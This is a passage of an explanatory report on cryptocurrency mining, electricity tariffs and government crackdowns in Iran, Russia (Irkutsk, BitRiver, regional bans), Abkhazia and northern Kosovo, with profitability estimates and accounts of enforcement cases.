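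The best-known allegation about Rafsanjan began as a rumour, and people stated it with more certainty as they repeated it. In January 2021 the journalist Masoud Nouri tweeted that there were rumours of a joint mine there between Chinese investors and a "military body". Iran International, a broadcaster run by exiles, added that this was presumably the Guards. By April it wrote that Nouri "broke the news" of the partnership, though he had still not named the organisation. In their lawsuit, the families now present a partnership with the Guards as fact. Their lawyers may have evidence that has not become public, but they also have a motive to assert the partnership, because their case depends on the coins being Iranian.

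Basij News, an outlet of the militia that the Guards command, attacked the Rafsanjan farm as an example of the favours Rouhani's government gave to "insiders". This counts against the allegation, although the Guards are not a single faction and the farm could still have had a partner among them. It suggests that any political protection the farm had came from the president's side.

Other claims concern cryptocurrency in general. *How Iran’s Cryptocurrency Gamble Empowers the Revolutionary Guards and Drains the State*, published by the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group, argues that cryptocurrency has strengthened the Guards. The research company Chainalysis finds that the Guards are using it more. Neither claim shows that the Guards mine cryptocurrency, since they could be paid in it.

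Among these sources, only Liu Ping was describing his own company's dealings, but he was promoting the business, and by "army" he may have meant the regular forces. Chinese miners probably sought the Iranian military's goodwill, and it is plausible that some Guards units mine with free power, but there is no public proof that the Guards owned or protected a large farm. If the Rafsanjan company did have allies in the military, they could not keep its power on once street protests began.

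### Unlicensed mining and the bill of December 2026

By January 2022 the Cambridge map showed almost no Bitcoin mining in Iran. The bans explain part of this, but unlicensed miners also had good reason to hide their location.

In October 2026 Mohammad Allahdad, the head of Tavanir, said that miners were still using more than 2,000 MW, four times the estimate of January 2021. More than 95% of them used unauthorised power, according to *استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز سالانه 2.5میلیارد دلار به کشور خسارت می‌زند* (عسگری, 2026), a report for an Iranian news site. On good 2021 machines, 2,000 MW would produce about 67 exahashes, or 7% of the world total, which would make Iran one of the largest hosts. But many of the machines are probably older and less efficient, and Allahdad did not explain how Tavanir had measured a load that is mostly hidden.

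His price figures do explain why so few miners are licensed. Iran offered the licence in 2019 as a way to earn money from miners. Licensed mining farms pay the export price, about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while farmers pay less than 0.2 cents for irrigation and other agricultural uses. At the mining income of late November 2026, both the good 2021 machine from the first section and the newer Antminer S21 XP would lose money on the licensed tariff, while the older machine would make a profit of about $2.45 a day on the agricultural tariff.

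Other miners use factory connections, tap the grid without a meter or run their own generators on gas. Tavanir has found about 3,000 MW of unmetered demand, part of it from mining. Alireza Salimi, a senior member of parliament, said inspectors had discovered 17,000 illegal sites and more than 300,000 machines since 2020. He put the cost to the country at $2.5 billion a year. His estimate looks high, since a constant 2,000 MW of electricity would be worth about $1.75 billion a year at the export price.

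War has made the shortage worse. Allahdad said attacks on Iran hit about 4,500 MW of the power industry's capacity, while the grid also had to supply steelworks and other factories. The capacity hit was more than twice the total load he attributed to mining, so miners were again only one part of a much larger problem. Even so, he reported that the electricity shortfall shrank by about 10,000 MW in the summer of 2026. Before winter, a vice-president warned that a lack of gas could force restrictions on factories, power stations and households.

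The authorities have been using smart meters and informants to look for unlicensed miners. By June 2026 they were offering rewards for tips, according to *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026). Allahdad complained that many owners paid only limited damages when caught. Salimi said that gaps in the law made effective action impossible and that some miners had clashed with officers.

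Parliament took up a bill to close those gaps. On 2 December 2026 it approved the first article, ПРАЙМ reported, under which anyone who mines with unauthorised electricity, gas or other fuel would have to pay two to four times the value of what they used. The state would confiscate the equipment, and repeat offenders could go to prison. As of early December, parliament had approved only that article, and the bill could not become law until the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and lawyers that reviews all Iranian legislation, had examined the finished text.

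The effect of the damages will depend on which price the courts use. At four times the agricultural tariff, the owner of a 2021 machine would pay at most 58 cents for each day of mining, less than a quarter of the machine's daily income in late November. At twice the export price, the owner would pay $14.40 a day, more than five times that income. Owners also have to weigh the chance of being caught, which is lowest for those who use generators, which Tavanir does not meter.

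## Russia: cheap Siberian power, legalisation and regional bans

Russia tolerated mining for years without regulating it, legalised it in 2024, and then began banning it region by region. Mining is still legal in most of the country. The Irkutsk region in eastern Siberia, which attracted many of the first miners, is now partly closed to them, and the founder of its best-known mining company is facing criminal charges.

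### Why miners came to Irkutsk

Soviet planners built three large hydropower stations on the Angara, the river that drains Lake Baikal, to supply aluminium smelters and other heavy industry. The dams produce electricity very cheaply, and for much of the year miners can cool their machines with outside air.

The authorities also kept the region's household tariff among the lowest in Russia. In 2021 a city household paid about 1.2 rubles (1.6 cents) per kilowatt-hour, far less than a business did. Cheap hydropower made this price possible, but the gap between the two tariffs made it worth mining in a flat or a garage. At 1.6 cents, the good 2021 machine from the first section cost about $1.15 a day to run, or 4% of its income in mid-July 2021. At the income rate of 6 December 2026, its owner would still have had about 75 cents a day left after paying that tariff, although Irkutsk's tariffs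 have risen since 2021.

A standard connection for a Russian house allows 15 kilowatts, enough for five of these machines. In the autumn of 2021 the region's governor, Igor Kobzev, wrote to Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Novak that electricity consumption had grown by 159% in a year, and he blamed unlicensed miners. The figure can't be true of the whole region, where smelters and other factories use most of the power, but it is more plausible as an estimate of the growth in home mining.

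Home miners did the most harm to neighbourhood lines and transformers, which were sized for houses that rarely use their full connection. The grid company blamed them for overloads and winter outages in the suburbs of Irkutsk. But the region has almost no piped gas, so many households also heat with cheap electricity. Mining machines draw the same power all year, while electric boilers draw the most on the coldest evenings. Miners probably used up the spare capacity, and heating then overloaded the lines. The regional power retailer, Irkutskenergosbyt, took suspected miners to court to make them pay the business rate.

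In July 2024 President Vladimir Putin told officials that mining used about 16 billion kilowatt-hours a year (an average of about 1,800 MW), almost 1.5% of Russia's electricity. Russia as a whole had enough spare power to sell some to miners in Kazakhstan and to supply Abkhazia. But Putin said mining was already causing shortages in the Irkutsk region and its eastern neighbours, Buryatia and Zabaikalye. The two largest power stations on the Angara, at Bratsk and Ust-Ilimsk, are in the north of the Irkutsk region. As in Kazakhstan, the lines can carry only part of the north's output to the south and east.

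### BitRiver and its foreign clients

Large farms could not get the household tariff, but they could set up next to a dam. BitRiver, a hosting company that Igor Runets founded in 2017, opened a farm of about 100 MW at Bratsk and soon had clients from the United States, Japan and China. Its main partner was En+, a group founded by the billionaire Oleg Deripaska that owns the Angara power stations and controls the aluminium producer Rusal. En+ supplied the farm with electricity and later formed a joint venture with BitRiver. For En+, a mining farm was, much like a smelter, a large and steady customer close to the power station. Home miners were much less welcome, because En+'s subsidiary Irkutskenergosbyt had to sell them power at the household price.

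On 20 April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US Treasury sanctioned a mining company for the first time, targeting BitRiver's Swiss holding company and ten of its Russian subsidiaries. The Treasury argued that BitRiver helped Russia make money from its natural resources by selling mining capacity abroad. It also considered the industry vulnerable to sanctions, because miners need imported machines and payments in ordinary money.

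American clients could no longer lawfully pay BitRiver to run their machines. Compass Mining, an American company that placed its customers' machines in other companies' farms, cut ties with BitRiver and tried to sell about $30 million worth of equipment in Siberia. BitRiver's American clients lost their sites because of their own government, while Russia still welcomed them, whereas foreign miners in Kazakhstan and Iran lost theirs because the host government turned against them.

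BitRiver kept operating after the sanctions. In June 2022 it agreed with the oil company Gazprom Neft to mine using gas that oil producers would otherwise burn off as waste. By its own account, BitRiver later had 15 sites with a total capacity of about 530 MW.

### The case against BitRiver's founder

BitRiver's most serious troubles came from inside Russia. In February 2026 a Moscow court placed its founder, Igor Runets, under house arrest. He is accused of hiding money or property that the state could have seized for unpaid taxes, according to Коммерсантъ's *ПСБ подал заявление о банкротстве основателя BitRiver Игоря Рунца* (2026).

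A second case followed in July. Вести.ru's *Основатель майнинговой компании BitRiver арестован по обвинению в мошенничестве*, which cites the business news outlet RBC, reports that investigators charged BitRiver's founder with fraud over mining equipment for En+ companies. They put the loss at almost 1 billion rubles, or about $12 million. En+, the alleged victim, had been BitRiver's most important partner. Коммерсантъ notes that BitRiver companies are also fighting more lawsuits against En+ companies than against anyone else.

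On 3 November a court in the Sverdlovsk region received a petition from the state-owned bank PSB to declare Runets bankrupt. Eight days later the court had not yet accepted it for consideration. The bank's deputy chairman explained in ПРАЙМ's *Банк ПСБ подал заявление о банкротстве основателя BitRiver Игоря Рунца* (2026) that Runets had guaranteed a loan to BitRiver-B, a group company that fell behind on its payments. The bank is seeking 773 million rubles (about $9.4 million).

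Reports differ on whether Runets was in custody or under house arrest. Вести.ru reported in July that a court had taken him into custody, and ПРАЙМ found a court record from the same month ordering custody for someone with the same full name. But Коммерсантъ described him in November as under house arrest. He may have returned to house arrest after July, but the newspaper was more likely repeating his status from February.

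BitRiver still existed in November, but some of its companies were under observation, the first stage of a Russian bankruptcy case. During this stage, managers stay in place under a court-appointed supervisor.

The regional bans may have contributed to the unpaid loan. The group had set up BitRiver-B to build a 100 MW farm in Buryatia, where the government began restricting mining in January 2025. But the bank has not blamed the ban, and the fraud charge concerns equipment, so the bans should not be treated as the sole cause of the collapse in the group's fortunes.

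### What the 2024 law allows

Russian officials had disagreed about mining for years. In January 2022 the central bank proposed banning it, along with most other cryptocurrency business. Putin replied within days that Russia's surplus electricity and trained staff gave it advantages in mining. The finance ministry wanted to tax mining. Sanctions strengthened the case for legalisation by increasing the value of exports that did not depend on Western banks.

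Putin signed the mining law in August 2024, and registration began that November. Russian companies and individual entrepreneurs may mine if they join a register kept by the tax service. Hosting companies have a separate register. Miners must report the coins they produce and give the authorities the addresses of the wallets that hold them.

Private citizens may mine without registering if their mining uses no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month. Two of the 2021 machines use 4,320 kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month and three use 6,480, so the practical limit is two, although a house's connection can supply five. At the income rate of 6 December 2026, two machines would earn about $114 a month before the electricity bill.

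Miners owe tax on the market value of their coins when they receive them, even if they haven't sold them. Companies pay the ordinary profit tax, which has been 25% since January 2025, and can deduct costs such as electricity. Individuals pay income tax. Parliament approved a wider package of cryptocurrency laws in July 2026, and Парламентская газета's *Цифровые активы по правилам* (2026) lists tax benefits for miners among the package's effects.

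In June 2025 Ivan Chebeskov, a deputy finance minister, estimated that only about 30% of miners had registered. Registration brought taxes and disclosure requirements but no cheaper power, so a home miner on the household tariff had little to gain from it.

The main law in the 2026 package, which Putin signed on 4 August, may make it harder for unregistered miners to sell their coins. From July 2027, only organisations on a state register may run a cryptocurrency exchange business, according to Xinhua's *Putin signs 1st law regulating digital currencies in Russia* (2026). The law counts two or more deals in a month, worth over 3.5 million rubles (about $43,000) in total, as such a business. At early December 2026 income rates, a farm of about 1 MW with Antminer S21 XPs would produce coins worth that much a month. But the definition refers to buying and selling, so it may not cover miners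 who only sell their own coins. Banks may also block suspicious transactions, and paying for goods with cryptocurrency inside Russia remains illegal.

For miners, the most important part of the 2024 law was the government's new power to ban mining in all or part of a region. Such a ban applies to registered miners too.

### The bans in order

The table lists the territories and end dates given in RIA Novosti's *В Москве и Подмосковье вступает в силу запрет майнинга криптовалют* (2026), along with the start dates of the Siberian bans.

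| Start | Territory | Period |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Six North Caucasus republics: Dagestan, North Ossetia, Ingushetia, Chechnya, Kabardino-Balkaria and Karachay-Cherkessia | All year, to 15 March 2031 |
| January 2025 | The Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine's Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions | All year, to 15 March 2031 |
| January 2025 | Parts of the Irkutsk region, Buryatia and Zabaikalye | Winter only, until year-round bans replaced it |
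| April 2025 | Southern Irkutsk region | All year, to 15 March 2031 |
| January 2026 | Most districts of Buryatia and Zabaikalye | All year, to 15 March 2031 |
| 15 August 2026 | Moscow, the Moscow region, and eight districts and the town of Lgov in the Kursk region | All year, to 31 December 2032 |

The winter bans ran from mid-November to mid-March. A farm that obeyed them lost a third of its annual running time, while its rent and loan payments continued. The government later decided that a winter ban was not enough for southern Irkutsk and banned mining there all year. A regional news agency still described the Irkutsk ban as seasonal in October 2026, apparently referring to the old rule.

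Resolution 936 extended the mining ban to Moscow, the Moscow region and parts of Kursk. The government published it on 31 July and it took effect 15 days later, far less time than many owners had needed to move their machines out of China in 2021. To comply, a registered miner near Moscow therefore had to switch off first and then look for a new site.

According to CNews's *В Москве запретили заниматься майнингом* (2026), the resolution amended the existing list of banned territories, so the government did not need a new law. It can add regions or change an end date just as easily. The bans in ten regions were set from the start to last more than six years, so they look more like long-term decisions about who should have the electricity than emergency measures.

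### What an unlicensed miner risks

Prosecutors usually charge unlicensed miners with offences involving electricity. Police found a mining farm near Irkutsk in October 2026 and were considering a charge of causing property damage under Article 165 of the criminal code. The most serious form of that offence carries up to five years in prison, while theft and fraud carry up to ten. Вести.ru reported that in September investigators opened a fraud case against a utility worker who allegedly ran mining machines for a year at the defence ministry's expense in a military town in the Irkutsk region.

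These charges fit miners who steal power better than miners who break a regional ban but pay for their electricity in full. A bill to punish illegal mining itself passed its first reading in the lower house of parliament on 27 May 2026. In October Irkutsk prosecutors still complained that the law on mining was unsettled, which suggests that the bill had not yet closed this gap in the law. According to Парламентская газета's *За незаконный оборот криптовалюты предлагают привлекать к уголовной ответственности* (2026), a separate bill that passed its first reading in July would make it a crime from July 2027 to organise cryptocurrency trading illegally. That bill is aimed at trading rather than mining.

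On 2 December 2026 Putin also signed a law that raises the maximum fine for running a business without registration or a licence to 1.5 million rubles (about $18,000) when the business causes large damage. Вести.ru's *Путин подписал закон об ужесточении наказания за экономические преступления* (2026) does not mention miners, but prosecutors could try to use the law against a commercial mining farm.

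The bill for stolen power can exceed the fine. Потапова (2026), in *В Кузбассе прикрыли незаконную криптоферму*, describes a sawmill in the coal region of Kuzbass whose owner had 40 mining machines drawing about 100 kilowatts through wires that bypassed the meter. The power company claimed 13.7 million rubles for 1.125 million kilowatt-hours, or about 15 cents each. The machines would have had to run continuously for more than 15 months to use that much, so the claim may include power for the sawmill. At 15 cents, a good 2021 machine would cost $10.80 a day to run, about four times what it earned in late November 2026. Stealing power is therefore profitable only if the chance of getting caught is fairly low.

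### Whether the bans worked

The government expected the year-round ban in southern Irkutsk to free about 320 MW. As in Kazakhstan and Iran, large registered farms were the easiest part of that load to remove, and the remaining operations were smaller and harder to find.

In October 2026 the regional prosecutor's office admitted that the Irkutsk region was still attractive to miners despite the bans. It told a meeting of officials and power companies that their joint work had brought "certain results", according to the Siberian Information Agency's *Иркутская область остается привлекательной для майнеров, несмотря на запреты* (2026). The officials still had trouble finding hidden farms and dealing with illegally imported machines and untaxed income. Earlier that month the agency reported that courts had cancelled 13 applications for subsidised grid connections since the start of the year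 because they showed signs of abuse.

Some miners have moved into the forest. In July police found a mining farm wired to a power-line pole near the village of Stolbova, according to RIA Novosti. In October they found another near the village of Kuda, with 18 machines in six soundproofed boxes. Коммерсантъ's *В лесу под Иркутском закрыли девятую за год незаконную майнинг-ферму* (2026) reports that this was the ninth forest farm of the year and that, according to the grid company, illegal mining had moved into the woods in an organised way.

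Police had seized just over 110 machines from the nine farms. At 3 kilowatts each, they would draw about a third of a megawatt, roughly a thousandth of the load the government hoped to remove. Either the police are finding only a small fraction of the hidden farms, or the ban has already pushed most of the large ones out. The second explanation is at least partly right, since a 30 MW farm is too large to hide in a forest. Forest farms also steal their power, so a ban on lawful mining does not reduce their profits.

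The best-known hidden farm of the year is weaker evidence about the bans because, like the sawmill, it was outside the banned territories. A deputy from Krasnoyarsk and a business partner set up a company called Medoyed ("honey badger") that allegedly mined in a forest under cover of beekeeping. Prosecutors say the company was not on the miners' register and had tapped the power company's transformers, according to CNews's *У депутата обнаружена нелегальная майнинг-ферма, замаскированная под пасеку* (2026). The prosecutors are suing for 13 million rubles, about $160,000, and the two men also face charges of theft and money laundering. The owners could have registered the farm and mined lawfully in Krasnoyarsk, so they were apparently avoiding the cost of electricity.

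National figures give no sign that the bans have reduced Russian mining. *Число майнинговых ферм в России выросло на 8%* (Сергеева, 2026) reports that the number of farms rose by 8% between late July and September 2026, and that Siberia had 23% of them. Krasnodar, in the south-west, had the fastest growth. The count started only a few weeks before the Moscow ban, and a new farm may be a container or a 100 MW site, so the 8% does not measure growth in power use. It could also include existing farms that were only recently discovered. However, Hashrate Index's estimates also show no fall in Russia's hash rate over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

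The bans may still have succeeded, because their purpose was to free electricity in particular places. A farm that moves from Irkutsk to a region with spare capacity no longer overloads Irkutsk's lines. Krasnodar is a worrying destination because it had its own power shortages in the summer of 2024. It also borders Karachay-Cherkessia, which has been closed to miners since January 2025, so some of Krasnodar's growth in mining farms may have come from there. However, the owners' previous locations cannot be determined from a count of farms.

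### Why some regions stayed open

Most of the regional mining bans reflect limits on the electricity supply. Southern Irkutsk, Buryatia and Zabaikalye depend on power lines from the north and west that have limited capacity. In the North Caucasus, grid companies had long struggled with theft and unpaid bills, and the war had damaged the grids in occupied Ukraine. The districts of Kursk where mining is banned include Sudzha, which Ukrainian troops captured in 2024. Bratsk, which is next to its own hydropower station, is north of the area covered by the ban in the Irkutsk region.

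Companies with power to sell had a reason to defend that boundary. The southern ban spares En+'s retail arm from subsidising some home miners, while its power stations can still supply large farms in the north at commercial prices. The arrangement also helps the grid, so the benefit to En+ isn't evidence that the company wrote the rules. Governor Kobzev, who had blamed miners for the region's shortages since 2021, openly asked for the year-round ban in the south.

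Evidence of official support for miners is clearer in Khanty-Mansi, the main oil region of western Siberia. In October 2026 the federal antimonopoly service proposed letting miners use underloaded substations there that belong to the state grid company Rosseti, the Siberian Information Agency reported. The substations were built for the oil industry, and Rosseti must maintain them whether or not anyone uses the power. Miners who pay for idle connections are therefore welcome customers, at least until an oil company or a data centre wants the capacity.

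Krasnodar doesn't fit this pattern well, because it is short of power in summer but mining is still legal there. Its miners may have had influential friends, or the government may not have got to the region yet. Mining was also legal in Moscow until August 2026, and miners there had two weeks' notice of the ban.

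## Abkhazia, northern Kosovo and Venezuela: mining under weak or divided authority

Abkhazia, a Black Sea territory of about 250,000 people, lies across the Russian border from Krasnodar. Miners there have at times used electricity that Russia supplied for free. Abkhazia broke away from Georgia in a war in 1992–1993, and few countries apart from Russia recognise it. In northern Kosovo, most residents are Serbs loyal to Belgrade, and for two decades they did not pay for the electricity that the government in Pristina supplied. In Venezuela, which had no such territorial dispute, the government left mining to a regulator headed by a powerful minister's protégé.

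People were mining in all three places before China's ban, and there is no evidence that any of the farms described below came from China.

### Abkhazia's half-cent electricity

Most of Abkhazia's own electricity comes from the Enguri hydropower plant. The dam and reservoir are in Georgian-controlled territory and the turbines are in Abkhazia, so neither side can run the plant alone. An informal agreement gives Abkhazia 40% of the output, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Despite Illegality, Crypto-Currency Mining Flourishes in Abkhazia*. The reservoir is low in winter, when people need the most heating, and Russia has usually covered the shortfall.

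Electricity in Abkhazia cost 0.4 rubles (0.5 cents) per kilowatt-hour in 2020. *Cryptocurrency Threatens Abkhazia’s Energy Access*, published by the Institute for War and Peace Reporting in early 2021, found that most residents did not pay for it, because the power company, Chernomorenergo, had no effective way to collect the money. A miner who did pay could run the good 2021 machine from the first section for 36 cents a day. In mid-July 2021 that machine earned nearly $28 a day.

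Many of the miners were ordinary households. JAMnews' *Why Abkhazia has become a 'cryptocurrency paradise'*, which summarises a 2021 report in the Russian newspaper Novaya Gazeta, quotes a man called Sergei who started when a machine cost as little as 20,000 rubles ($270). Two or three machines brought in about 50,000 rubles a month, which supported his family in winter when they had no other income.

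Kirill Bazilevski, who advises investors in Abkhazia, told the newspaper that most of the large farms had been bought with Russian money, sometimes with a local person as the nominal owner. But in July 2020 the head of Abkhaz customs, Guram Inapshba, said that no foreigners in the country were financing mining and that several dozen Abkhazians were importing the machines. Both men could be right, because an Abkhazian can import machines for an investor who stays in Russia.

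Declared imports were also too small to account for the industry. They totaled 42 million rubles ($572,000) in the first half of 2020, enough to buy at most 2,100 machines at Sergei's price, with a combined load of about 6 MW. In an early round of disconnections, Chernomorenergo cut off 15 farms with a capacity of almost 9 MW, according to BTCBIT's *Government of Abkhazia Cuts Off Power to 15 Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities*. Most machines must have arrived earlier or avoided customs. Nobody has published reliable figures on how much capacity belonged to local and foreign owners, but Russian investors probably owned a large part of it, even if most miners were local.

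### Ban, legalisation and renewed ban

Abkhazia's rules on mining changed repeatedly, and the authorities sometimes offered miners legal terms and banned them at the same time.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | Ban on mining, but not on importing machines |
| September 2020 | Mining becomes legal again, at special tariffs |
| December 2020 | New ban on mining, with imports also forbidden |
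| 2022 | Government approves special tariffs for miners, although mining is still banned |
| December 2023 | Parliament allows courts to confiscate machines |
| December 2024 | Parliament debates a permanent ban but does not complete it |
| 2026 | Temporary ban on importing and using machines, to the end of the year |

Mining was legal in Abkhazia for less than three months in 2020. A miner named Andrei bought two machines that October and ran them for six weeks before the new ban. The better one would have earned about 75,000 rubles in that time, and he was trying to sell it for 250,000. The authorities had a practical reason for the ban, since the Enguri power plant was about to close for repairs until May 2021.

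Enforcement in Abkhazia was energetic but had little lasting effect. Police disconnected 230 farms in one week in March 2021. The fine later stood at 200,000 rubles ($2,200) per kilowatt, or about $6,600 for one good 2021 machine. Yet the authorities returned some equipment to owners who promised to take it out of Abkhazia, according to JAMnews' *Abkhazia toughens fight against cryptomining*. Electricity use meanwhile rose from 2 billion to 3 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

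Large farms could also avoid criminal charges. JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"* reports that criminal liability began at 300 kilowatts, or about 100 machines. The interior minister, Robert Kiut, complained that whenever police found a farm that size, several owners came forward and divided the load among themselves, so each faced only an administrative penalty. The penalties covered only illegal connections to Chernomorenergo's grid, so miners with their own small hydropower plants could operate freely. Otar Khetsia, by then head of customs, doubted that tougher laws would help when "we don't catch or prosecute murderers".

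In December 2024, Adgur Kharazia, a member of parliament who opposed mining, shot a colleague dead and wounded another while parliament was considering a permanent ban. Witnesses cited by JAMnews said the lawmakers had been arguing about whether to let miners use small hydropower plants. Benson (2024), in *Abkhazia sees the Kremlin’s dark side*, called the motive unclear and thought the wider economic crisis was a likely cause. A few months later, the bill had still not received its second reading.

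### Officials who owned or protected farms

In July 2021 Abkhazia's president, Aslan Bzhania, told his cabinet that government employees were among the owners of mining machines. He hinted that officials were sabotaging the mining ban and ordered district and town leaders to dismiss or reprimand the head of any village where they found a mining farm, according to CoinDesk's *Abkhazia to Punish Public Officials for Illegal Crypto Mining* (2021).

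Around the end of 2023, the authorities found a large crypto-mining farm at Akarmara, a former mining village. Social media users claimed it had 500 machines and belonged to an influential associate of the president. A week later the interior ministry named two ordinary residents as the owners and apparently counted 108 machines, though JAMnews' *Large crypto-mining farm discovered in Abkhazia; owner said to be "influential person"* seems to have swapped the two numbers. A Telegram channel, citing unofficial sources, reported that the head of the district administration had resigned over the discovery and listed the head of the local power utility among the other people affected.

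The claim about the president's associate is still a rumour. If it is true, his connections kept his name out of the official record but did not protect the farm. In Kazakhstan, by contrast, the new government published the names of well-connected owners after their patron lost power.

Less important miners paid for simpler protection. One paid a watchman to look after three machines in an abandoned sanatorium in the resort of Gagra. After the December 2020 ban, the watchman was afraid of getting caught and asked him to take them away, so the miner sold them. A bribe or a friendly official might keep inspectors away, but illegal miners could not go to the police, and thieves who knew this emptied whole farms almost in the open.

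Miners in Abkhazia kept operating under three presidents: Raul Khajimba, Bzhania and Badra Gunba. Khajimba was in power when the 2018 ban began, and he resigned in January 2020 after protests that four-hour daily blackouts had helped to provoke. Bzhania, whose government legalised mining and then banned it, resigned in November 2024. Miners needed cheap power, and they needed village heads, electricity workers and neighbours to keep quiet. Most of these people stayed in place when the president changed.

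### The winter of 2024–2025

Free electricity from Russia mattered more to mining in Abkhazia than any local official did. Interfax's *Abkhazia tightens control over electricity consumption* (2023) reported that Russia began charging Abkhazia a commercial price in November 2023. The price was 3.90 rubles per kilowatt-hour, almost ten times what consumers had paid in 2020, and the bill for two months came to 900 million rubles ($9.7 million). Russia suspended its financial aid on 1 September 2024, after Abkhazia withdrew a law that would have helped Russians buy apartments there, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Protests Push Abkhazia's President Out for Fourth Time*.

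That winter the reservoir was very low and the government didn't have the money to buy enough power. Residents got electricity for 4 hours and 40 minutes during the day, JAMnews reported. Schools closed for a week, and the authorities ordered internet providers to restrict access to try to cut mining machines off from their pools. The acting prime minister, Valeri Bganba, said mining farms were using 40–45 MW, about half the shortfall or a little more, according to CryptoNewz's *Abkhazia Cuts Citizens’ Internet Access in Bid to Stop Crypto Mining*.

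Even if Bganba was right, Abkhazia would still have been about 40 MW short without any mining. Mining had probably also declined by then. Annual electricity use rose by about a billion kilowatt-hours between 2019 and 2022, equivalent to an average of 114 MW. If at least half of that increase came from mining, miners were using more power in 2022 than in the far worse winter two years later. Low water and the loss of Russian money explain the timing of the crisis better than mining does, although mining made it considerably worse.

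Russia resumed free electricity supplies on 23 December 2024, providing 327 million kilowatt-hours. Chernomorenergo expected this to last until about 18 February, even with six-hour blackouts. Mining farms drawing 40–45 MW for those eight weeks would have used 55–62 million kilowatt-hours, nearly a fifth of the total.

Russia was therefore paying for some of the mining, but that doesn't mean it wanted to. *The Other Bitcoin Boom*, a 2024 article by Neil Barnett for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that miners in Abkhazia and other Russian-backed territories operate under the Kremlin's patronage and produce coins for covert operations. His best evidence comes from Transnistria, a breakaway part of Moldova, where a businessman promoted mining and was later sanctioned for funding Russian intelligence projects. For Abkhazia he cites little more than the low price of power. But the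 Kremlin raised that price and withheld aid, which is hard to reconcile with support for mining. Individual Russian investors may have had political connections in Moscow, but state policy made their farms harder to keep running.

### Meters and the Russian bill in 2026

By late 2025 Abkhazia's electricity use had fallen from its 2022 peak of almost 3 billion kilowatt-hours to about 2.1 billion. The energy minister, Batal Mushba, credited the campaign against illegal connections, according to Caucasian Knot's *The Abkhaz authorities announced the introduction of preferential electricity tariffs* (2025). The drop equals the power used by about 34,000 good 2021 mining machines running all year, or one for every seven residents. Some of the drop must have come from households that used less power once they had to pay for it.

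Raids alone cannot explain the fall. The authorities identified 2,059 machines in 2024, according to Caucasus Watch's *Separatist Abkhazia Strengthens Fight Against Cryptocurrency Mining* (2025), and those would have drawn only about 6 MW. Recent finds have been smaller. Caucasian Knot's *A mining farm was discovered in Abkhazia* describes 49 machines in a barn, connected through an illegal transformer. In *45 майнинг-аппаратов изъяли в в селе Пакуашь* (2026), the government news agency Apsnypress reports another 45 at a private house that September. Caucasian Knot also reported that police took three machines from a flat in Tkuarchal in late November.

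Meters have probably done more, because a miner who keeps a machine on a balcony to hide it from the police will find it much harder to hide its electricity use from a working meter. By September 2026 Chernomorenergo had installed about 26,000 meters and was collecting about 70% of what customers owed, according to Apsnypress. In October the company said the new meters had reduced the load on the grid by 30–40%, though Apsnypress did not report which months the company had compared.

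The government also has more reason to care about each machine. It bought about 10 million kilowatt-hours from Russia in November 2026 for some 90 million rubles ($1.1 million), according to Interfax's *Абхазия закупила в ноябре в России почти 10 млн кВт.ч электроэнергии* (2026). That is 9 rubles, or 11 cents, per kilowatt-hour. At this price, powering one good 2021 machine costs almost $8 a day, about four times what it earned in early December.

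Mushba expects no rolling blackouts this winter because the reservoir's water level is 50 metres higher than a year earlier. But Abkhazia still has a yearly deficit of 600–700 million kilowatt-hours, and the head of Chernomorenergo warned that it could not cover the cost, which he put at 3–3.5 billion rubles ($37–43 million) a year, if free Russian supplies stopped in 2027–2028. The temporary mining ban expires at the end of 2026, so miners could return and add to demand just as the government may have to start paying for this electricity.

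### Northern Kosovo's unpaid electricity

Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, but Serbs in four northern municipalities (North Mitrovica, Leposavic, Zubin Potok and Zvecan) did not accept the authority of its government. They had not paid for electricity since the war of 1998–1999, and their consumption cost about €12 million a year. Until 2017, customers elsewhere in Kosovo paid an extra 3.5% to cover it, according to the magazine Prishtina Insight. After a court ruled that charge illegal, the state grid operator, KOSTT, had to pay instead.

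This arrangement existed because Pristina could not collect the bills without a confrontation, and it survived several changes of government. No official had offered it to miners. Prishtina Insight (2022) reported that residents of the north rented out attics, basements, garages and whole houses for mining. Some machines may have belonged to people from elsewhere, but the reports describe many small sites and no large relocated farm.

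Free power attracted miners, though mining was then so profitable that they hardly needed it. One local miner who did pay for electricity told Reuters that he spent about €170 a month on it and made about €2,400 in profit. A neighbour with the same machines and no electricity bill would have earned only about 7% more. The lack of billing perhaps helped miners more by hiding them, since nobody was checking why one house used as much power as ten.

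In December 2021 a unit at one of Kosovo's two main power plants failed while imported electricity was very expensive, and the government began cutting power to consumers. In early January 2022 it banned mining throughout the country. Police had seized nearly 430 machines by 12 January, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. At 3 kilowatts each, they would have drawn about 1.3 megawatts.

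The finance minister, Hekuran Murati, said the machines police had seized used as much electricity as 500 homes and cost up to €120,000 a month to run, Alice Taylor reported for the Albanian news site Exit. That is up to €1.4 million a year, about an eighth of the estimated bill for the whole north. Murati may have used that winter's high import prices, which would exaggerate the proportion. Still, a few hundred machines were enough to annoy the taxpayers covering the bill.

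Police also raided sites in Albanian-majority areas, where they seized 70 machines that week, according to The Journal, an Irish news site, but the northern raids became part of the dispute with Serbia. On 14 April 2023, Orthodox Good Friday, officers seized 174 machines in Zubin Potok, and they took another 20 two days later, bne IntelliNews reported. The Serbian government's office for Kosovo called the first raid harassment of Serbs. An aide to Kosovo's president replied that Serbia was openly supporting crime, according to Digital Moneybox's *Police in Kosovo Seize Crypto Mining Rigs From Serbs*. Serbia could make the raids politically difficult for Kosovo, but it could not stop them or get the machines back.

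Northern households kept getting free electricity for about two years after the government banned mining. Under an EU-brokered agreement, a Serbian-owned supplier began billing northern customers in early 2024. By November 2026 politicians were arguing about the price. The opposition politician Janina Ymeri complained that other people in Kosovo paid up to 22.4% more than Serbs in the north, according to Zëri's *Ymeri* (2026). The economy minister, Artane Rizvanolli, did not deny that the north paid less and said the energy regulator should monitor the market, as *Ministrja Rizvanolli s’e mohon se serbët në Veri e paguajnë më lirë* (2026) reports.

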